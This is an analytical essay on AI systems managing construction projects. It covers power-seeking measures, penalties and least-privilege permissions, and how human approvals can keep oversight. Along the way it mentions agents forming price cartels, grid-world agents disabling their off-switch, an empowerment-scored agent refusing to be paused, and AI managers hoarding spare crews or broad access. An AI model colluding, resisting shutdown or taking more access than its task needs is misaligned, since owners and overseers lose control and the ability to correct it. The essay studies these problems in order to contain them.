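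Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. The arithmetic is right, but retraining an accountant as a high-voltage electrician takes more than a few weeks. The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the explosion comes when the last manual tasks disappear, and Binder assumes they already have. The main question is therefore when AI and robots will be able to do nearly all industrial work, which can't be determined from the 2017 tables. Vasco Grilo made a similar complaint when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

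Lazarus (2026), in *Forget robots on assembly lines*, reports that the startup Foundational Industries raised $25 million to build factories that AI runs from end to end, beginning with enclosures for data-center computers. Its chief executive, Jonathan Winer, said that the company had already built "the entire factory in software", using emulators. This shows the company's intent, but not that its AI can run a real factory, where problems such as sheet metal shortages occur. The $25 million would pay for only about a twentieth of the fictional robot factory.

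If physical output did double every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. The effect on any AI's power would depend on how thousands of separate factories were handed over. If they went to different owners and the AI managers kept no access, the managers would gain no power, however fast the factories multiplied. A little retained access hardly matters in one building, but it would spread to every new factory if each one copied the last one's control software.

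### One model on hundreds of sites

Unreviewed spending, like retained access, can add up across projects. Suppose the same model manages 400 data centers like the fictional one, each for a different owner who accepts $10 million of unreviewed spending. Together, copies of the model could commit $4 billion before anyone reviewed it.

Influence over suppliers adds up in the same way. At $12 million per site, the 400 projects buy $4.8 billion of backup generators. If independent buyers split this evenly among three manufacturers, each would get $1.6 billion. If the model slightly favors one of them and recommends it 60% of the time, that manufacturer gets about $2.9 billion. A person signs every order, and every order looks reasonable because the generators do the job. But the manufacturer now depends on the model's recommendations, and no owner can see this from a single purchase.

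One system has controlled several buildings without AI. A building management firm once invited IBM security testers to attack its systems. The testers found devices that shared passwords and broke into a central server that controlled several other sites in North America. A tenant at one of those sites would have had no reason to know the server existed.

One objection is that 400 copies of a model are not one agent. Each *instance*, or running copy, has its own instructions, records and owner. Two instances trying to book the same production slot for a transformer are competitors, and neither has access to the other's offer. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly argued that sharing information is a technical problem within a single unified system, or among systems with exactly the same aims, but that parties with different aims have reasons to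 keep their preferences to themselves, which is part of why economies need prices.

This is a good answer to the idea that one mind is secretly running 400 sites. It works less well against coordination between instances that can talk to each other, since Andon Labs' vending-machine agents formed price cartels even though they were competitors. It doesn't address the generator example, where the instances didn't coordinate. They share a preference because they share the training, and they would act on it even if each ran on a computer with no connection to the others.

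The 400 instances also share a developer, so one update could change overnight how all of them choose suppliers. The developer might intend the change or fail to notice it, or an intruder in its systems might cause it. The influence might then belong to the developer or the intruder rather than the AI, but the owners would be equally unaware of it.

Owners can test in an afternoon whether instances share a preference. They could give 20 instances the same three generator bids, shuffle the manufacturers' names among them and see whether one name keeps winning. They can also require the vendor to keep each project's memory and credentials separate, to block messages between instances except through ordinary business channels, and to install updates on a few sites first.

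Someone still has to compare suppliers across projects. A lender that finances 30 of the sites could do this, and so could an insurer. The AI's developer is best placed to do it, but owners who compete with each other won't want it pooling their contracts, and it would be checking its own product. An outside auditor could work without the full contracts, because supplier names, amounts and dates from each project would be enough to show that one manufacturer was winning far more often than its prices explained.

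## Whether managing construction requires an AI to gain power

If an AI's influence can add up across hundreds of sites, developers might add a power penalty to its objective, so that it learns to avoid power. One argument holds that this would also stop it from doing useful building work:

1. Putting up a building requires control of land, money, labor and machines.
2. Whoever manages the work must hold that control.
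3. Control of this kind is power in the sense that worries AI safety researchers.
4. So an AI that avoids power can't manage construction.

Each step sounds plausible, partly because the meaning of "control" changes during the argument. It first means that somebody can get a site fenced, a deposit paid and a crew moved, but by the last step it means that a single system can use the land, money and crew for any purpose.

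### What the building needs

Construction requires control of physical things. Somebody has to keep strangers off the land, pay for the transformers and tell the crane operator where to put them. But a project needs less control than these tasks suggest. The data center's owner can buy a finished brick wall without commanding any robots, and might need a crane for only eleven weeks.

One party also doesn't have to hold all the control. On an ordinary project, the owner, the lender, the contractor and the building department each hold part of it, and the building still goes up. Dividing control does waste time, because work can wait wherever one party depends on another. Someone who accepts the argument could cite this delay, but it only shows that a single holder might be faster. Whether the manager has to be that holder depends on how well planning works when other people make the decisions.

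### Planning without deciding

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can use very capable AI without handing over their important decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Drexler grants that speed favors direct AI control in what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic plans take effect over months or years, so their quality matters more than how quickly they are chosen. They can still include fast reactions. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for a very quick response to an attack.

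In a later essay, Drexler proposes organizing AI systems as an "open agency," in which different systems propose plans, criticize them, carry them out and check the results. He gives building a factory as an example. For the data center's cooling, three AI systems could each propose a design, and a fourth could look for faults in them. The owner would choose a design, and the AI manager would buy the equipment with a fixed budget and a delivery date. An independent engineer would report on whether the cooling works. A very capable model could fill any of the roles, so the arrangement doesn't require weak AI.

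In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that a bounded task, such as construction with a fixed budget and completion date, doesn't give a system the usual reasons to gather resources, because finishing on time and within budget means using fewer of them. This is right about budgets but less convincing about deadlines. An AI manager with a 95% chance of finishing by June could raise it to 99% by keeping a spare crew on call, reserving a second crane and discouraging the owner from interrupting the work. Bounding the task limits the gain from such steps but doesn't eliminate it.

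Drexler also expects rivals and critics to make it hard for the systems to collude. But similar models can miss the same faults without colluding, as with permit reviews.

Carlsmith describes a similar division of labor but draws a more cautious lesson from it. He imagines four AI systems doing a chief executive's planning. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems is pursuing the company's earnings, but together they plan as a single agent would. Splitting the AI manager into four programs therefore doesn't give the owner any control. People control only the steps they perform themselves, and only if what they do can change the outcome, so a person who approves everything has formal authority but not real authority.

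A right to approve can also matter as much as a right to act. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent without access to something may still decide who else gets it, and that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An AI manager without the bank password could still release $8.4 million for generators if the payment software pays every invoice the AI marks as correct. An owner who wants to separate planning from payment has to trace what happens after each approval.

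### The cost of waiting for people

The best argument for giving the AI manager full control is that people are slow. Carlsmith expects AI systems that plan and act for themselves to be very useful, and thinks people who perform some of the steps will become more of a "drag" as the rest of the system speeds up.

Suppose the data center takes 100 weeks to build, and ten of the 40 large commitments each hold up the work for three working days while they wait for a signature. Those six weeks of delay cost the owner $6 million, or 1.2% of the budget. Few owners would give up control of $425 million to avoid that. But if robots and better planning made everything else ten times faster, the other 94 weeks would shrink to about nine and a half, and the six weeks of waiting would make up almost 40% of the schedule.

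The owner could make the approvals faster instead of removing them. If each signature took half a day, all ten would take one week. The owner could also approve some purchases in advance under set conditions, which is how Drexler proposes to handle surprises. Fast approvals would require someone with authority to be available every day and to follow the project closely enough to decide in half a day. That's expensive for a small builder but not for a company spending $500 million.

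Competition makes this harder, because an owner who skips the approvals might open first and sign up the tenants. Carlsmith compares the problem to carbon emissions. The owner benefits from moving faster, while much of the risk from a badly behaved AI falls on other people. Each project may add only a small risk, but these risks accumulate over many projects. Rivals can also push each other into taking more risk than any of them wanted.

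Drexler thinks senior decision-makers will keep their authority anyway, since giving up decisions brings more risk and less benefit the higher their level. This is plausible for choosing a site or a general contractor, but less reassuring for the thousands of small decisions on a building site, many of which are closer to his tactical cases.

Carlsmith also notes that competition doesn't always ruin safety. Drug companies compete to be first, but regulation and legal liability limit what they can sell. Construction has similar pressures, since a lender can refuse to finance a project in which no person approves the large contracts. If lenders and insurers made human approval a standard condition, an owner couldn't gain much by skipping it. So far there's little sign of such a standard for AI managers. Until there is one, owners who build with their own cash will probably have the strongest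 incentive to give AI managers more autonomy.

### When control counts as power

Turner and colleagues' definition of power helps to show which kinds of control should worry an owner. Turner and colleagues write it as a formula, slightly simplified here:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V(R, s) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is the agent's current situation, called a state.
- *R* is one possible goal, written as a score for every state. *R*(*s*) is the score for the current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't change where it already is.
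- *V*(*R*, *s*) is the highest total score the agent could get for that goal, starting from *s* and making the best possible choices.
- *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. A score one step later counts *γ* times as much.
- *E* is the average over many goals. Whoever uses the formula chooses which goals to include and how much weight each one gets.
- (1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ* turns the total into something like an average score per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit when the future counts heavily.

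In the simplest case, every goal gives each outcome a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent picks one outcome and stays there. If it can choose from *n* outcomes, its power is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). With only one outcome available, the agent has a power of 0.5. With three it has 0.75, and with 99 it has 0.99.

An AI manager that may buy generators from any of three approved suppliers is like the agent with three outcomes, or even the agent with one, since the owner gets generators whichever supplier it picks. A manager that holds $12 million in cash is closer to the agent with 99. Both managers control the purchase, but the cash can serve far more goals. So some of the control a project needs is not the worrying kind of power. Whether it is depends mostly on the conditions attached to the control.

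The formula measures what the agent could bring about, so legal rights affect the result only if they stop something from happening. An AI manager that can't sign anything still has a lot of power if its owner signs whatever they're given.

Nobody can calculate this number for a real building site. It would depend on whether three suppliers count as three outcomes or one, and on which goals go into the average. For now, the formula is more useful for comparing two arrangements than for measuring either one.

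### What a penalty would do

Alexander Turner, the lead author of that work, also developed a way to train agents to have less effect on their surroundings. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls it *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent its assigned task and a set of extra goals. The agent never has to pursue the extra goals, but it loses points when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

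Penalty(s, a) = the sum over all extra goals *i* of |Q(i, s, a) − Q(i, s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = the sum over all extra goals *i* of Q(i, s, ∅)

Adjusted score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

Here *s* is again the state, *a* is an action and ∅ is doing nothing. *Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) is the total score the agent could expect on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that goal. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the score for the assigned task. The vertical bars mean gains and losses both count toward the penalty. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a share of what the agent could already achieve, and *λ* (lambda) sets the weight of that share.

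Suppose the AI manager has three extra goals, and doing nothing would keep its expected scores on them at 10, 10 and 20, for a total of 40. Ordering a fence lowers the second score to 9, a change of 1, or 2.5% of the total. Getting the password to the project's bank account raises the scores to 20, 20 and 30, a change of 30, or 75%. Turner's default value of *λ* is 0.67. If each action is worth 0.3 points for the assigned task, the fence scores 0.3 − 0.67 × 0.025, or about 0.28, and the password scores 0.3 − 0.67 × 0.75, or about −0.20. The AI manager therefore orders the fence and doesn't get the password.

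Turner penalized gains as well as losses because an agent that is about to be switched off can keep its abilities by disabling the switch. That's a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. He tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without causing damage. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. A version that penalized only losses avoided the crate and the person but still disabled the switch. The full version, which also planned several steps ahead, avoided all three problems and two others. As few as five random extra goals were enough to make a simpler version cautious.

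If the penalty counts losses, an AI manager that holds the budget is penalized for pouring a $10 million slab, because this uses up money that would have served other goals. If its three scores fell to 8, 8 and 14, the change would be 10, or 25% of the total, far more than for the fence. A strong penalty of this kind could stop the work. But if the owner holds the money and the AI could never have spent it on anything else, pouring the slab hardly changes what the AI can do, and the penalty nearly disappears. So the penalty blocks construction mainly when the AI manager holds the resources itself.

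Doing nothing can cause harm on a building site, yet Turner's formula always gives it a penalty of zero. When a load is hanging from a crane, the formula should compare the AI's actions with a planned safe stop instead.

Some evidence suggests that penalties needn't ruin performance. Turner reports that his method also worked in more complex simulations without making agents worse at their tasks. *RLVP* (2026) tested a related kind of training, which rewards the final result and subtracts points for harmful steps along the way. Agents trained only on results solved one task but broke its rules in nearly every attempt. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and the success rate stayed high. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell about sixfold. The agent succeeded 9.7% of the time with the penalty and 12.2% without it. That gap could easily be chance, but success rates this low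 are weak evidence about how much a penalty hurts performance. The penalties covered rules that a program could check, which would include "don't dig outside this boundary" but not "don't gain influence over the general contractor."

Some researchers would rather score an AI on how much power the people around it have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that this might be safer than giving highly capable systems ordinary goals, and calls for independent attempts to break the approach. An AI manager scored this way would have a reason to keep the owner able to change the design or sell the site. But *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) found that such an agent would probably protect its own existence and sometimes refuse to let people pause it, if refusing would increase human power overall. That's a serious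 drawback on a site where anyone who sees a trench wall moving should be able to halt the work.

### How strong the penalty should be

A small invented example shows how the strength of a penalty affects the work. Suppose the owner can let the AI manager advise, act with capped authority or act with full authority. The project is worth 6, 9 or 10 to the owner, in units of $10 million, and gives the AI a power of 1, 3 or 8. Each arrangement gets a score of

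value − L × power,

where *L* is the strength of the penalty. Declining the project scores zero.

| Arrangement | Value | Power | Score at L = 0.1 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 6 | 1 | 5.9 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Capped authority | 9 | 3 | 8.7 | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| Full authority | 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 2 | −14 | −46 |

Full authority scores highest when *L* is below 0.2, because its value is 1 higher than that of capped authority and its power is 5 higher. Capped authority scores highest from 0.2 to 1.5, and advising from 1.5 to 6. Above 6, even advising scores below zero, so the AI declines the project. Similarly, Turner's agents never finished their task when he set *λ* above 1, because finishing would have ended the episode and their ability to pursue any other goal.

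A very strong power penalty would therefore block useful building, but a moderate one would not. The developer doesn't have to find the perfect strength, since the strongest penalty in the range for capped authority is 7.5 times the weakest.

This result depends heavily on how much value the project loses while people review decisions. Capped authority has to be worth more than about 7.1, or $71 million, to be the best option at any strength. If it were worth 7 instead of 9, the AI would go straight from full authority to advising when *L* passed about 0.57. At $1 million for each week of delay, the owner could lose nearly 19 more weeks to approvals before the value of capped authority fell to that threshold. On these numbers, slow approvals are a nuisance on today's projects, but they could undermine the case for capped authority on projects where each week of delay costs ten times as much.

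### Who predicts how much power a task needs

A penalty on all power treats authority the owner granted the same as authority the AI acquired during the work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests the more precise aim of discouraging models from gaining more power than necessary. Before an agent starts a task, other models could predict what types of power it will need and how much. Models could also watch for agents that exceed this and penalize them.

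In the invented example, suppose the prediction is 3 and the penalty applies only to power above that. Advising then scores 6, capped authority scores 9, and full authority scores 10 − 5*L*, where *L* is the strength of the penalty. Capped authority wins whenever *L* is above 0.2, and the AI never declines the project, however strong the penalty. This would be a clear improvement, but the result depends heavily on the prediction. If the prediction were 8, full authority would win at any strength, because none of its power would count as excess. If it were 1, advising would win whenever *L* was above 1.5.

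The AI manager shouldn't make this prediction itself, for the same reason a contractor shouldn't set its own budget. Another AI could do it, but it might share the manager's habits, and would have to learn about the project from someone other than the manager. The owner has the right incentives but often doesn't know what the work involves. The best starting point is probably a human construction manager who has finished similar buildings, since the owner can find out what authority that person had and which parts they used.

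How much power an AI manager needs also depends on how it does the job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting an agent to the permissions its plan requires isn't enough, because another plan might do the job well with fewer. To buy transformers, for example, the AI might watch prices and pay a deposit the moment they drop, which requires access to the bank account. Or it might draft an order for a person to sign two days later. If both plans get the transformers there on time, the AI doesn't need the bank account, but a predictor that sees only the first plan would conclude that it does. This matters because, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a tool with more access when one with less would do.

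Software can already make simple predictions of this kind. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested a system that works out an agent's permissions from the text of its task when someone assigns it. The agent has no part in that decision and never receives credentials the system hasn't approved, so it can't misuse them however clever it is. But a task like "get the data center open by June" could justify almost any permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear how to divide up a task, and that someone could manipulate the instructions to make a request broader than intended.

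The predictions should therefore cover small tasks, such as getting three quotes for switchgear, and expire when the task ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends permissions that change with the task and explicit authorization for anything beyond them.

Some predictions of what access the AI manager needs will be too low, and the owner will find out when it asks to do something it isn't allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging authorization systems by how many attacks they stop, how often they refuse legitimate requests, and how much of people's time they take. Suppose the AI manager reaches its limits 40 times in a month and the owner's staff judge 30 of those requests reasonable. If most of the 30 were for the same kind of order, the owner should raise that limit. Predictions that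 are too high are harder to notice, because an AI with unnecessary access to the bank account never has to ask for it. The owner can check for unused permissions every month and remove them, which at worst causes a short delay when the AI needs one again.

### Which rights the AI manager needs

For each right over the data center, the owner can ask how much the construction would suffer if a person kept that right, and what else the AI manager could do with it.

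The AI manager doesn't need to hold any of the eight rights below for the building to be built. It does need to read the project's records and contact the people doing the work. Andon Labs' agents relied on both when they fitted out the shop and the café.

| Right | What the AI manager needs | What the owner loses by keeping the right entirely | Who decides, or what limits the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
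| Title to the land | Only to prepare the decision | Almost nothing | The project company holds title, and a person chooses the site |
| Permits | Only to prepare the decision | A few days of waiting for signatures | The project company holds the permits and licensed professionals seal the drawings. The AI may submit routine filings |
| Large contracts | Only to prepare the decision | Up to several weeks if the signers are slow | A person signs, or approves the terms in advance |
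| Small orders | May hold it within limits | About 260 interruptions | A limit on each order and on the total between reviews |
| Payment | Only to prepare the decision | Very little, since invoices are rarely urgent | A person releases the money after checking a delivery record that the AI can't edit |
| Site instructions | Only to prepare the decision | Minutes or hours when conditions change | The contractor's superintendent adopts or rejects each proposal |
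| Robot missions | May hold it within limits | Much of the speed of a robot fleet | A surveyor sets the boundary and depth, and separate software enforces them |
| Stopping work | May hold it within limits | Seconds that could prevent an injury | The AI may start a planned safe stop. It can't block a person's stop or approve a restart |
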